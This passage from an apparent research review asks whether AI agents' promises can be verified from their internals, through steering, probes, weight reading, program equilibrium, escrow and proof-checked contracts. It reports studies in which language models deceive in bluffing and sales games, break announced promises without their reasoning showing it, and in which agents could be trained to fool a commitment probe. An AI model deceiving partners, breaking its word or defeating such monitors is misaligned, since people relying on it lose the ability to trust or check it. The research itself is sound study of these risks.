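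The direction is also hard to identify. The researchers rebuilt it from three new sets of prompts, and the new vectors were nearly identical to one another but almost perpendicular to the original. They pushed the model towards defection about as well as the original did, but at a strength where the original raised the probability of "Cooperate" to 82 per cent, the new ones gave 12 to 46 per cent. Three random vectors also changed the probabilities a good deal, though not consistently towards either word. Since several different directions can evidently change which word the model favours, there is little reason to treat any one of them as the model's willingness to cooperate.

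That willingness also depends heavily on the prompt and the partner, so the same weights can produce full cooperation or almost none. Three larger models, with 32 to 72 billion parameters, cooperated in every round against copies of themselves when they had to answer in one word. This gave them a score of 2 on a scale from 0, where both players always defect, to 2, where both always cooperate. Their average scores fell to between 0.24 and 0.74 in six other games with the same structure, which called the moves "Circle" and "Square" and didn't mention the equilibrium. The payoffs also changed, so the wording may not explain the whole drop. When the two largest models reasoned step by step in the original game, they scored 0.00 and 0.08. All three defected almost every time against Llama-3-8B, which started defecting early.

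### Features for sacrifice and generosity

An earlier study avoided the problem of a model that doesn't name its move. In *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, Chojnacki (2025) had Gemma-2B play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which "green" meant cooperate and "blue" meant defect. He steered the model with individual features from a sparse autoencoder and looked for steering strengths at which the two colours together took nearly all the probability. He then gave the model all 64 possible histories of three rounds (four outcomes per round) and measured the probability of its fourth move.

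Steering with a feature labelled "sacrifice" changed the average probability of defection from about 55 per cent to 22 per cent in one direction and 69 per cent in the other. In individual histories, the effect often didn't rise steadily with the strength of steering. Chojnacki tested 2,339 features in both directions, and among so many, some will have large effects on one word for reasons unrelated to their labels. The features for "green" and "blue" also changed the choice strongly. Swapping the meanings of the two colours would help to show whether the "sacrifice" feature favours cooperation or only the word "green".

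In a preliminary test, Chojnacki ran a larger model, Mixtral 8x7B, at a low temperature of 0.1, which makes the output less random. Even against an opponent that always cooperated, the model defected more than 60 per cent of the time in some games and almost never in others with identical prompts, so a partner who had watched one game would have learned little about the next.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, tested whether one direction works across several games. They began with the Dictator Game, in which one player divides 100 units of money and the other has no say. Llama-3.1-8B gave away 46.4 per cent on average when the prompt did not describe its character, 49.1 per cent when the prompt described it as generous, and 22.1 per cent when the prompt described it as selfish. The researchers compared the generous and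 selfish prompts and selected the 2,048 sparse-autoencoder features that differed most, about 0.02 per cent of the total.

They then swapped the features' activations between the two conditions. Most of the effect came from 328 features relatively more active on multi-step reasoning tasks than on quick associative ones. Setting these to their "selfish" values under the generous prompt lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for an equal number of features chosen at random from outside the two groups.

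The researchers also built a steering vector from the features and applied it without any persona in the prompt. It shifted choices in the same direction in several other games, including the Trust Game, in which an investor decides how much money to send to a trustee, that amount grows, and the trustee decides how much to return. As the investor, the model sent 16.4 per cent of its money without steering, 43.2 per cent with the vector added and 2.8 per cent with it subtracted.

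This is the best evidence so far that a social leaning carries over from one decision to another, but a simpler explanation is that steering pushed the model toward larger numbers. In every one of these games, the generous or fair choice was also the larger number. As a control, the researchers steered the model on three reasoning puzzles with numerical answers and found almost no change. But those puzzles have correct answers, which may make the model's responses hard to shift. A better control would ask the model how much it would keep, so that a generous answer is a smaller number.

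For commitments, the trustee's role matters more than the investor's. Like the seller's agent in the earlier example, the trustee chooses after the money has arrived and gains nothing by returning it. The reported tests cover only the investor.

### When a choice becomes fixed

Measuring a model's leaning in advance does not show when the model decides. Two recent papers use "commitment" to mean the point at which a choice becomes settled, not a promise that someone else can rely on. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, looked for this point in the written reasoning of four models in five situations that reward deception: bluffing at cards, guiding someone through a maze for a fee per instruction, giving investment advice on commission, selling a used car with hidden faults, and negotiating a job offer. None of the prompts asked for deception.

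For each state of a game, the researchers generated several responses and kept one honest and one deceptive response where both occurred. They then cut the reasoning off after a given sentence, had the model continue it 50 times, and counted how many continuations ended in deception. Suppose 10 of 50 do so when the reasoning stops after sentence 11, and 32 of 50 when it stops after sentence 12. Sentence 12 then raises the rate of deception from 0.20 to 0.64. The researchers call a rise of more than 0.3 at one sentence a commitment juncture. A rise of 0.3 is about three standard errors with 50 samples, so chance alone would rarely produce it.

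The share of deceptive responses with a jump, a single sentence at which the outcome changed sharply, ranged from 16.0 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B to 58.2 per cent for the smallest model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen. On average, the first jump came 57 to 67 per cent of the way through the reasoning. In three of the four models, most deceptive responses had no jump. The rate of deception may have risen gradually in these responses or been high from the start.

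The researchers also showed human readers 100 excerpts that stopped just before the jump, and the same excerpts with the next sentence added. The share that a majority judged deceptive rose from 26.1 to 78.7 per cent, so people can usually see the change in the text. Okcu and colleagues found something similar in the key-and-door grid, where the model typically settled on a move about halfway through its reasoning.

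Some of the deception labels are loose. In the maze, any move off the shortest route counts as deceptive, even if the guide misread the map. Arghal and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B, one of the four models here, often makes bad moves because it represents the grid imprecisely. The card game has a clearer label, since the model knows which cards it holds and states a rank that doesn't match.

Merrill and Srivastava also trained classifiers to spot the jumps and tested each in a situation it had not been trained on. Classifiers based on the wording transferred poorly, but those based on changes in the model's attention, the mechanism that draws information from earlier tokens, transferred better. The researchers then found a set of fewer than 10 per cent of the attention heads in one situation, and editing those heads' outputs suppressed jumps towards deception in the others. This suggests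 that quite different kinds of deception share some computation, at least in these models.

Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, studied a simpler choice. They gave Qwen 0.8B, a very small model, a question and two documents with incompatible answers, such as 1922 and 1985 for the date of Ireland's independence. Using a difference of averages, as in contrastive activation addition, they found a direction in layer 13 that tracks which document the model follows. On new questions, 99.4 per cent of the time, an answer from the second document scored higher along this direction than an answer from the first. This held when they swapped the order of the documents, so the direction doesn't just track position.

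The signal was strongest at the answer tokens and much weaker at the end of the prompt or the start of the response, so reading the choice from the answer tokens is close to reading the answer. Steering gives better evidence that the direction matters. In 200 cases, the model followed the second document 51.5 per cent of the time without steering, 74.7 per cent when the researchers steered it towards that document, and 32.2 per cent when they steered it the other way. Random vectors changed almost nothing. However, steering changed only about one answer in five. In Gemma 3 1B, it changed the source of only 28 answers out of 960, compared with 2 for a random vector.

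Even when the prompt asked the model to describe any disagreement, it mentioned the conflict only 35.3 per cent of the time. The best signal of whether it would do so appeared in layer 17, before the response began. This signal was less accurate than the one for the choice of document, separating answers that refused to pick a side from plain one-sided answers 85.4 per cent of the time. For a partner who has to act first, though, it is more useful than a stronger signal that appears during the answer. Steering with two directions, one towards disclosing the conflict and one against falling back on a single source, made the model mention the conflict in 46 of 109 one-sided answers that had ignored the request.

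*How Language Models Choose Sides* reports that Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10 per cent of trials when the system prompt and the user gave it incompatible instructions. A linear probe on the model's activations identified which instruction it followed, with 97 per cent balanced accuracy (the average of the probe's accuracy on the two outcomes), 17 points better than a baseline that used only metadata about each trial. Steering made the model follow the system prompt more often.

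### Whether agents keep their promises

These experiments find either a general leaning or a decision already under way, mostly in one or two small models and one prompt format. A commitment would be a rule connecting an earlier statement to a later choice, so that an agent who has promised to cooperate does so even when it would gain more by defecting. We can test whether agents behave as if they had such a rule by having them announce an action and then choose freely.

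*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with nine frontier models in six games. In the Diner's Dilemma, for example, five people split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 to the diner and costs 8, while a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each person gains 5 − 2 = 3. If one person promises to order the cheap dish but orders the expensive one, that person gains 10 − (8 + 4 × 2)/5 = 6.8, and the others gain only 1.8 each.

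The models departed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of scenarios on average, ranging from 29.4 per cent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. They helped themselves 72.9 per cent of the time when doing so would not harm the group, and 38.4 per cent of the time when it would.

These figures are weaker evidence about promises than they seem, because the researchers assigned the announcements instead of letting the models make them. They covered every possible combination, including some that no sensible player would choose, and the prompt told the model to maximise its own payoff. The study therefore shows that an announcement attributed to a model does little to constrain it when it has instructions to do something else. The researchers also had another model rate the reasoning in 20,428 broken promises. For most models, the reasoning usually showed little awareness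 of breaking a promise, so someone monitoring it for talk of deception would miss most of these cases.

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, let the models make their own announcements. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of each game, and in every round each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action and then acted. How often the agents acted against their announcements depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never did so in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so that matching the others gives the best reward. It did so 61.9 per cent of the time in a game where someone has to volunteer to give up some reward. Llama-4-Maverick's rate ranged from 10.2 to 98.6 per cent, depending on the game.

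Breaking an announcement didn't always hurt the others. In the Diner's Dilemma, the Llama agents usually announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. They broke their word 98.4 per cent of the time and earned 2.99 each on average, almost the most that everyone can earn together. The GPT-5.2 agents broke their word about as often, but by ordering the expensive dish, and earned 2.00. The Claude agents all broke their word in the first round, but only 6 per cent did in the second, after they had seen the results. How often they kept their word changed within a single series of rounds, although their weights stayed the same.

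In the conditions with the most broken announcements, more than 90 per cent of the breaks already appeared in the agent's private plan, so a partner who could read those plans would often have had a warning. GPT-5.2 in the volunteering game was an exception, since only 4.5 per cent of its breaks followed the plan. The researchers caution that a plan is also text the model generated and may not reflect the computation behind its choice.

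Neither study looked at activations, and there seems to be no published experiment that decodes a promise from a model's activations, though one may exist in such a new field. Shi and colleagues suggest probes as a next step for the one-shot games. Decoding whether a model has made a promise should be easy, because the promise is in its context, just as the object's name was in the robots' instructions. Predicting whether the model will keep the promise would be more useful.

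Unlike most dispositions, commitments can be labeled, because researchers can observe whether the agent keeps each promise. They could train a probe on the activations when the agent announces its commitment and test whether it predicts the later action. The probe would need to beat a strict baseline, since the model and the game alone are often enough to predict the action. A fairer test would keep the game the same, vary how much the agent gains by breaking its word, and check whether the probe predicts which promises it will keep. This would also help distinguish an agent that has a rule about promises from one that keeps them only while it benefits from doing so, as Claude Opus 4.6 may have done in the game that rewards matching effort.

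## What a partner would have to read before relying on a commitment

The theory of commitment begins with cases in which giving up a choice makes someone better off. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. If he says he won't go higher, the seller has little reason to believe him, because both know he would rather pay $17,000 than lose the house. Suppose he then makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can believe him.

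The buyer's bet with a third party works only if it is irrevocable and the seller can see it. Schelling points out that the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, which would undo the commitment.

A promise is a commitment to the other party in a bargain, and people need one whenever a deal leaves somebody with an incentive to cheat. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner, if only the prisoner could bind himself not to inform on him. Both may search desperately for a way to do this and find none. Companies can bind themselves more easily because others can sue them. This "right" to be sued lets a company borrow money, even though it looks like a burden.

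A seller's agent that has to ship goods after the buyer has paid is in the prisoner's position. It would gain from being able to bind itself to ship, because otherwise a careful buyer won't pay.

### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) showed how ordinary software could solve this problem. Two players in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma each submit a program, and a computer runs both. A program is also a file, so each program can read the other's text. For example, both players could submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

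With the payoffs used earlier, the two copies cooperate and each player gets 3. If a player submits anything else, the other program defects and that player gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. The commitment is credible because the other player's program reads the same text that determines the choice. Tennenholtz also proved that in any game, programs of this kind can sustain every outcome that gives each player at least as much as they could secure if all the others tried to hold their payoff down.

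Programs that cooperate only when their texts match would defect against a program that behaves identically but has one extra space. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call these equilibria "very brittle". They study programs that run the opponent's program and respond to what it does. Such programs need a way to stop, or each would simulate the other simulating it for ever. One way is to cooperate unconditionally 5 per cent of the time and otherwise copy the opponent's simulated move. Two such programs always end up cooperating, after about 20 nested runs on average. A program that always defects averages only 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 against them.

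FairBot, which Barasz and others described in 2014, uses proof instead of simulation. It cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots will cooperate, even though each needs a proof about the other. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains this with Löb's theorem. Let P be the statement that both cooperate, and let □P mean that P has a proof. If P has a proof, each program can prove that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. This argument is itself a proof that □P → P. Löb's theorem holds that a system that can prove □P → P can also prove P, so a proof of P exists, and both programs cooperate once they find it.

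### When the program is a trained network

A buyer who receives a network's weights has the complete program, but it is hard to use in any of these ways. Lin and colleagues call this difficulty a "representational bottleneck". A neural policy consists of millions of numbers with no evident structure, and many different sets of numbers give the same behaviour. For example, one tiny network might compute 3 × max(0, 2x) and another 2 × max(0, 3x). Both give 6x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, but a program that compared their weights one by one would find them different and defect.

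Simulation works better. A buyer with a copy of the agent can show it an invented case in which the payment has arrived and see whether it ships. But each run tests only one input, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different prompts of 100 tokens. Proving how the agent will behave on all of them is no easier. Lin and colleagues cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can decide how every program will behave. The theorem doesn't rule out checking a network of fixed size on inputs of limited length, since someone could in principle try them all, but 10⁵⁰⁰ is too many to try.

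Researchers have recently begun to test whether language models can read weights directly. In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), Liu and Yang found that the language model GPT-6 Astra, working without tools, could reliably read networks of 353 weights but did worse at 3,457. The maze agent has 3.5 million weights. In *Weight Oracles* (2026), a small language model learned to simulate small transformers from their weights. Its accuracy first stuck at 45 per cent because it had learned a shortcut that ignored the weight matrices. Once the researchers broke the computation into steps, it reached 99.0 per cent on transformers it hadn't seen. But simulating a network only gives its answer to one input, which the buyer could get by running the network.

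A claim to have read a network's weights also needs controls. *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?* (2026) describes two useful ones. The first rearranges the weights without changing what the network computes, so a correct reading should stay the same. The second withholds the weights to show how much the reader could have guessed from the task alone.

Lin and colleagues avoid the problem by having agents write their policies as source code. A language model reads the opponent's code, writes a policy in response, and improves it using the results of play. This worked in several small coordination games and in a foraging game on a grid. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) also found that language models could write a game-playing strategy as code before they could write it as weights. If an agent let a short program make the promised choice, the buyer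 would be back in something like Tennenholtz's setting. The buyer would need to check that the program really makes the choice, and would no longer need to understand the network. But many promises, such as a promise to give honest advice, are hard to write as a short program.

### Four conditions

Nobody seems to have published a test that looks for a promise to another party in a network's weights. The nearest match is *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025), which trained models to bring up a particular topic whenever a secret phrase appeared, then trained an add-on that lets a model describe in words how its weights had changed. "If you see this phrase, talk about this topic" has the same form as "if the buyer pays, ship the goods". But the test checked whether the model could name the topic, not the phrase that triggers it. The method also needs the weights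 from before and after the change, and a buyer would usually have only the finished network.

Other studies of "commitment" in language model agents measure something different. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) uses the word to mean that an agent has settled on an interpretation of its task, and found no direction in the activations specific to this. *NeuroState-Bench* (2026) asks agents side questions to check whether they keep the commitments in a task, and scores that included neural signals did not consistently beat simpler measures. A reading of the network should at least be better than asking the agent.

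Before paying, the buyer would want evidence on four points. The first three apply the tests of decodability, control and exclusivity to a promise:

1. The reader can find both the trigger and the promised response.
2. That item causes the choice.
3. Nothing else in the network overrides it when breaking the promise pays well.
4. It is still there when the choice comes, after any training and editing in between.

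A network small enough to write out shows how the first two can hold while the third fails. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) explains how to build exact if-then rules from single neurons. Suppose an agent has two inputs, where "promised" is 1 if it has promised to ship, "paid" is 1 if the buyer has paid, and each is otherwise 0. One neuron computes max(0, promised + paid − 1), which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. The network's score for shipping is 10 times that neuron's output, and its score for keeping the goods is twice their price. A reader who found the neuron would have the right trigger and the right response. Turning it off would stop the agent from shipping, so the neuron also causes the choice. At a price of 3, shipping scores 10 and keeping scores 6, so the agent ships. At a price of 6, keeping scores 12, so the agent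 breaks its promise.

A computer can check the whole policy of a network nearly this small. Gross had language models write all the weights of networks that control a simulated taxi, then used a program called a model checker to compute the probability that each network meets a requirement. The check covers every situation the network can reach in a formal model of its environment, not just a sample of test cases. One requirement was that the taxi finish two jobs and, until then, never have less than 4 units of fuel while carrying a passenger. In all six runs, the language models produced a network that met this requirement with probability 1.

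Two of Gross's results bear on the third and fourth conditions. In one run, a language model edited a network to correct its mistakes on a list of situations. The share of situations in which the network chose an optimal action rose from 37.9 to 98.4 per cent, but the probability of meeting the fuel requirement fell from 1 to 0. Another edit restored it. In a separate test, six networks written for two jobs all completed both with certainty, but two never completed a third. The original check could not have caught this because it stopped after the second job.

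These networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and the largest environment had 16,496 states. The networks had no memory, so an agent built this way could keep a promise only if its inputs included a record of the promise. The method also needs a formal model of the environment, and nobody has one for the situations in which language models make promises.

### Four places to store a promise

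A developer who wants an agent to keep a promise could try to store that promise in the prompt, in activations, in the target of an internal search, or in a disposition spread across many weights.

| Where the promise is stored | Can a reader find the trigger and response? | Does it cause the choice? | Can something override it? | Does it survive training and editing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | Easily, given the real prompt | Partly | Yes, including later text | No, anyone who controls the prompt can delete it |
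| A direction in activations | Only while the network processes a relevant case | Sometimes | Probably, though nobody has tested it | Unknown, and someone can stop adding a steering vector at any time |
| The target of a search | Yes, if the network stores it separately | Yes, for choices the search makes | Yes, by habits outside the search | No, one edit replaces it |
| Many weights together | Only in tiny networks | Yes | Only tests can show | Perhaps, against small local edits |

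Text is the easiest form to read, because "ship the goods once the buyer has paid" states both the trigger and the response. The buyer still needs to know that the agent will actually receive this prompt. Even then, text has only a weak effect on behavior, as shown by the models that often departed from announcements in their prompts. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) starts from the point that text alone cannot make an agent comply, since the agent may make mistakes, pursue other interests, or follow instructions hidden in a web page.

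The buyer can't read a direction in the agent's activations until the network processes the case in question, so the buyer would have to rehearse that case beforehand with a copy of the agent and take the reading then. If the agent can distinguish a rehearsal from a real sale, the reading may not apply to the sale. The choice of direction also matters, because several nearly unrelated directions have shifted the same model's choice between cooperating and defecting.

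If the premises behind retargeting held, the target of a search would be the best place for a promise, because the reader would have one item to inspect and the agent would plan to achieve it. But a search finds whatever satisfies its target, including outcomes nobody intended. An agent whose target is "a parcel leaves the warehouse after payment" might ship an empty box. Schelling observes that visible loopholes weaken a threat because the threatened party expects the party making it to use them, and a capable search would also find loopholes that neither party had seen.

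A promise could also exist only as the combined effect of many weights, as it may in an honest person. It could work without anyone locating it, but the buyer could then judge it only by the model's behaviour. It wouldn't necessarily be permanent, either. In the Craftax agent, copying at most 1 per cent of the weights changed which goal it pursued. Training can also produce a disposition narrower than it looks. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) describes edits that write the effect of sixteen worked examples into a model's weights. The edits usually left the model's general abilities intact, but their effect didn't carry over to differently worded prompts. A promise stored this way might hold for one phrasing of the buyer's request and fail for another.

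### How accurate a reading must be

Suppose that trusting the seller's agent pays the buyer 3 if it honours its commitment and −20 if it doesn't, while declining the deal pays 1. If p is the probability that the agent honours the commitment, trusting is better when

3p − 20(1 − p) > 1

This gives 23p > 21, or p > 0.913. The threshold is high because the loss from one broken promise is as large as the gain from several honoured ones.

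Suppose the buyer starts with a 0.70 probability that the agent is committed, perhaps because 70 per cent of similar agents have a commitment that they always honour, and the rest always break their word. Trusting the agent without a reading would give an average payoff of −3.9. Now suppose a reading comes out "committed" for 95 per cent of committed agents and 30 per cent of uncommitted ones. Out of 1,000 agents, 665 of the 700 committed ones and 90 of the 300 uncommitted ones pass, so the probability that an agent that passes is committed is 665/755 = 0.88.

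This is still below the threshold. Trusting would now pay 0.26 on average, so the buyer should decline. Catching more of the committed agents would hardly help, since even a reading that passed all 700 would raise the probability only to 0.89. The 30 per cent has to fall. The calculation is easiest in odds, which the reading multiplies by the ratio of its two rates:

(0.70 / 0.30) × (0.95 / f) > 21 / 2

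Here f is the share of uncommitted agents that pass, and 21/2 is the threshold in odds form. The result is f < 0.211.

| Uncommitted agents that pass | Probability that a passing agent is committed | Average payoff from trusting it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| 21.1% | 0.913 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.957 | 2.01 |
| 5% | 0.978 | 2.49 |

The limit on f depends on the buyer's starting probability. A buyer who starts at 0.50 needs f below 9 per cent, and one who starts at 0.30 needs it below 3.9 per cent. The reading therefore has to be most accurate in markets where few agents are trustworthy.

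A second reading with the same error rates would raise the probability to 0.96, but only if its errors were independent of the first one's. Two probes trained on the same examples would probably misclassify the same agents, so the second would add almost no information.

These figures assume that a committed agent always keeps its word, which the third and fourth conditions have to ensure. If f is 10 per cent, a passing agent is committed with probability 0.957, and the buyer can accept at most a 4.6 per cent chance that a committed agent gives in to temptation or loses its commitment before the choice. Even with a perfect reading, the buyer could accept at most an 8.7 per cent chance.

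### Reading and binding

Tennenholtz's players are safe because the program they read is the program that runs. But the developer of the seller's agent keeps the weights and can change them after the buyer has looked. A developer with enough access to write a commitment into a network could also remove it. Researchers have traced refusal in chat models to a small part of activation space, and anyone who can edit that part can switch refusal off. A commitment stored in one readable place would be easy to verify, but it would be just as easy to delete.

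Reading shows the buyer what the agent is like at one moment, so something else must bind it until it makes the choice. One option is to freeze the agent. In remote attestation, a machine provides evidence of which software it is running, and the same technique could in principle show that the weights the buyer inspected are still in use when the payment arrives. The evidence would have to cover the prompt, any steering vectors and any code that can overrule the network, because each of these can change the choice while the weights stay the same. It also matters who could authorise a change, for the same reason that the house buyer's bet fails if the seller can pay to cancel it. Even a frozen agent still reads new messages, so someone might persuade it to break its promise.

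Another option is to bind the agent's actions without looking inside it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists escrow payments, assurance contracts and legal contracts as devices that could enforce agents' commitments. Suppose that the seller in the worked example leaves a deposit of 18 with a third party, which goes to the buyer if the goods don't arrive. A broken promise now costs the buyer 2 instead of 20, and the condition for trusting becomes

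3p − 2(1 − p) > 1

which holds whenever p is above 0.60. The buyer who starts at 0.70 can trust the agent without any reading, and the agent has less to gain by cheating.

Schelling's other remedy, for deals that can be divided, is to split the deal into small parts. If the buyer pays in ten instalments and stops at the first breach, the worst an uncommitted agent can do is cheat on the first one. The buyer then loses 2 and earns 0.9 by declining the other nine, a total of −1.1. If the starting probability that the agent is committed is 0.70, the buyer's average payoff is at least 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × (−1.1) = 1.77, compared with 1 for declining the whole deal.

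Ciliberto and colleagues have built a stricter version of this approach. Two parties sign a contract in a formal language, and the agent works inside a controlled environment called the Airlock. Before each action, such as a payment or a booking, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action complies with the contract, and the Airlock carries it out only if a small program accepts the proof. In their example, a travel agency's agent arranges a family's trip on a budget of 2,000 euros, may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and may send the passport only to the consulate. The Airlock holds a 300-euro fee and releases it when the agent proves that it has booked every night and the family has its visa. If the agent tries to book a partner hotel that pays the agency a commission but is rated below 7, the Airlock doesn't make the booking.

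The researchers prove that the terms hold throughout, even if the agent is malicious, because the method does not depend on what the agent wants. The guarantee does assume that the parties correctly describe what each tool does and that the contract expresses what they mean. For terms that need judgement, such as whether a hotel is good enough, the parties choose a model in advance and accept its verdict as the truth. The paper covers one agent under one contract.

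### The cases for and against reading

The best argument for readable commitments is that some promises can't be checked from outside. Schelling notes that a person who has sold a vote in a secret ballot can't show the buyer how they voted, and that nobody can measure whether a government tried "as much as possible" to raise exports. Software agents will make promises like these. An agent that learns a client's top price while negotiating might promise not to use it when it later works for somebody else. If it then drives a hard bargain, nobody can tell from the logs whether it used the price. A deposit doesn't help if nobody can tell whether to pay it out, and a rule about actions doesn't help because the promise is about the agent's reasons. Evidence about the agent's computation could help, even from an imperfect reading, because the partner's probability that the promise is being kept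 only has to pass a threshold.

A buyer could copy an agent whose weights are available and offer the copy a thousand different bribes, which is impossible with a human negotiator. Apart from any deliberate randomness, a frozen network behaves the same way whenever it receives exactly the same input, so it can pass these tests and cheat in the real case only if something in the input distinguishes the two. Making the tests realistic is difficult, but it is a better-defined problem than judging a stranger's character.

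The best argument against relying on the reading is that sellers have a reason to defeat it. The 30 per cent in the example applied to agents that nobody had designed to pass. Once sellers know that buyers use a particular probe, they can train agents until the probe reads "committed", whether or not the agents will keep their word. If uncommitted agents come to pass 95 per cent of the time, a pass leaves the buyer's estimate at 0.70, where it started. Keeping the probe secret would help for a while, but each pass or refusal gives sellers some information about it. Laboratory measurements of the error rate can't settle this, because buyers need the rate for agents built after the test became known.

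The third condition would be hard to meet even if sellers were honest. Mini and colleagues seem to have missed some of the maze agent's cheese-seeking mechanisms, and that network is far smaller than a language model.

Reading can also harm the agent's side. A buyer who can inspect the seller's agent for its promise to ship may also find the lowest price it would accept, so the seller would want a neutral inspector who reports only on the promise. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that credible commitments can enable extortion and brinkmanship as well as cooperation, because a threat also works better when the victim can verify it. Schelling made a similar point about the secret ballot, which makes votes harder to sell but protects voters from threats, because they cannot prove that they obeyed.
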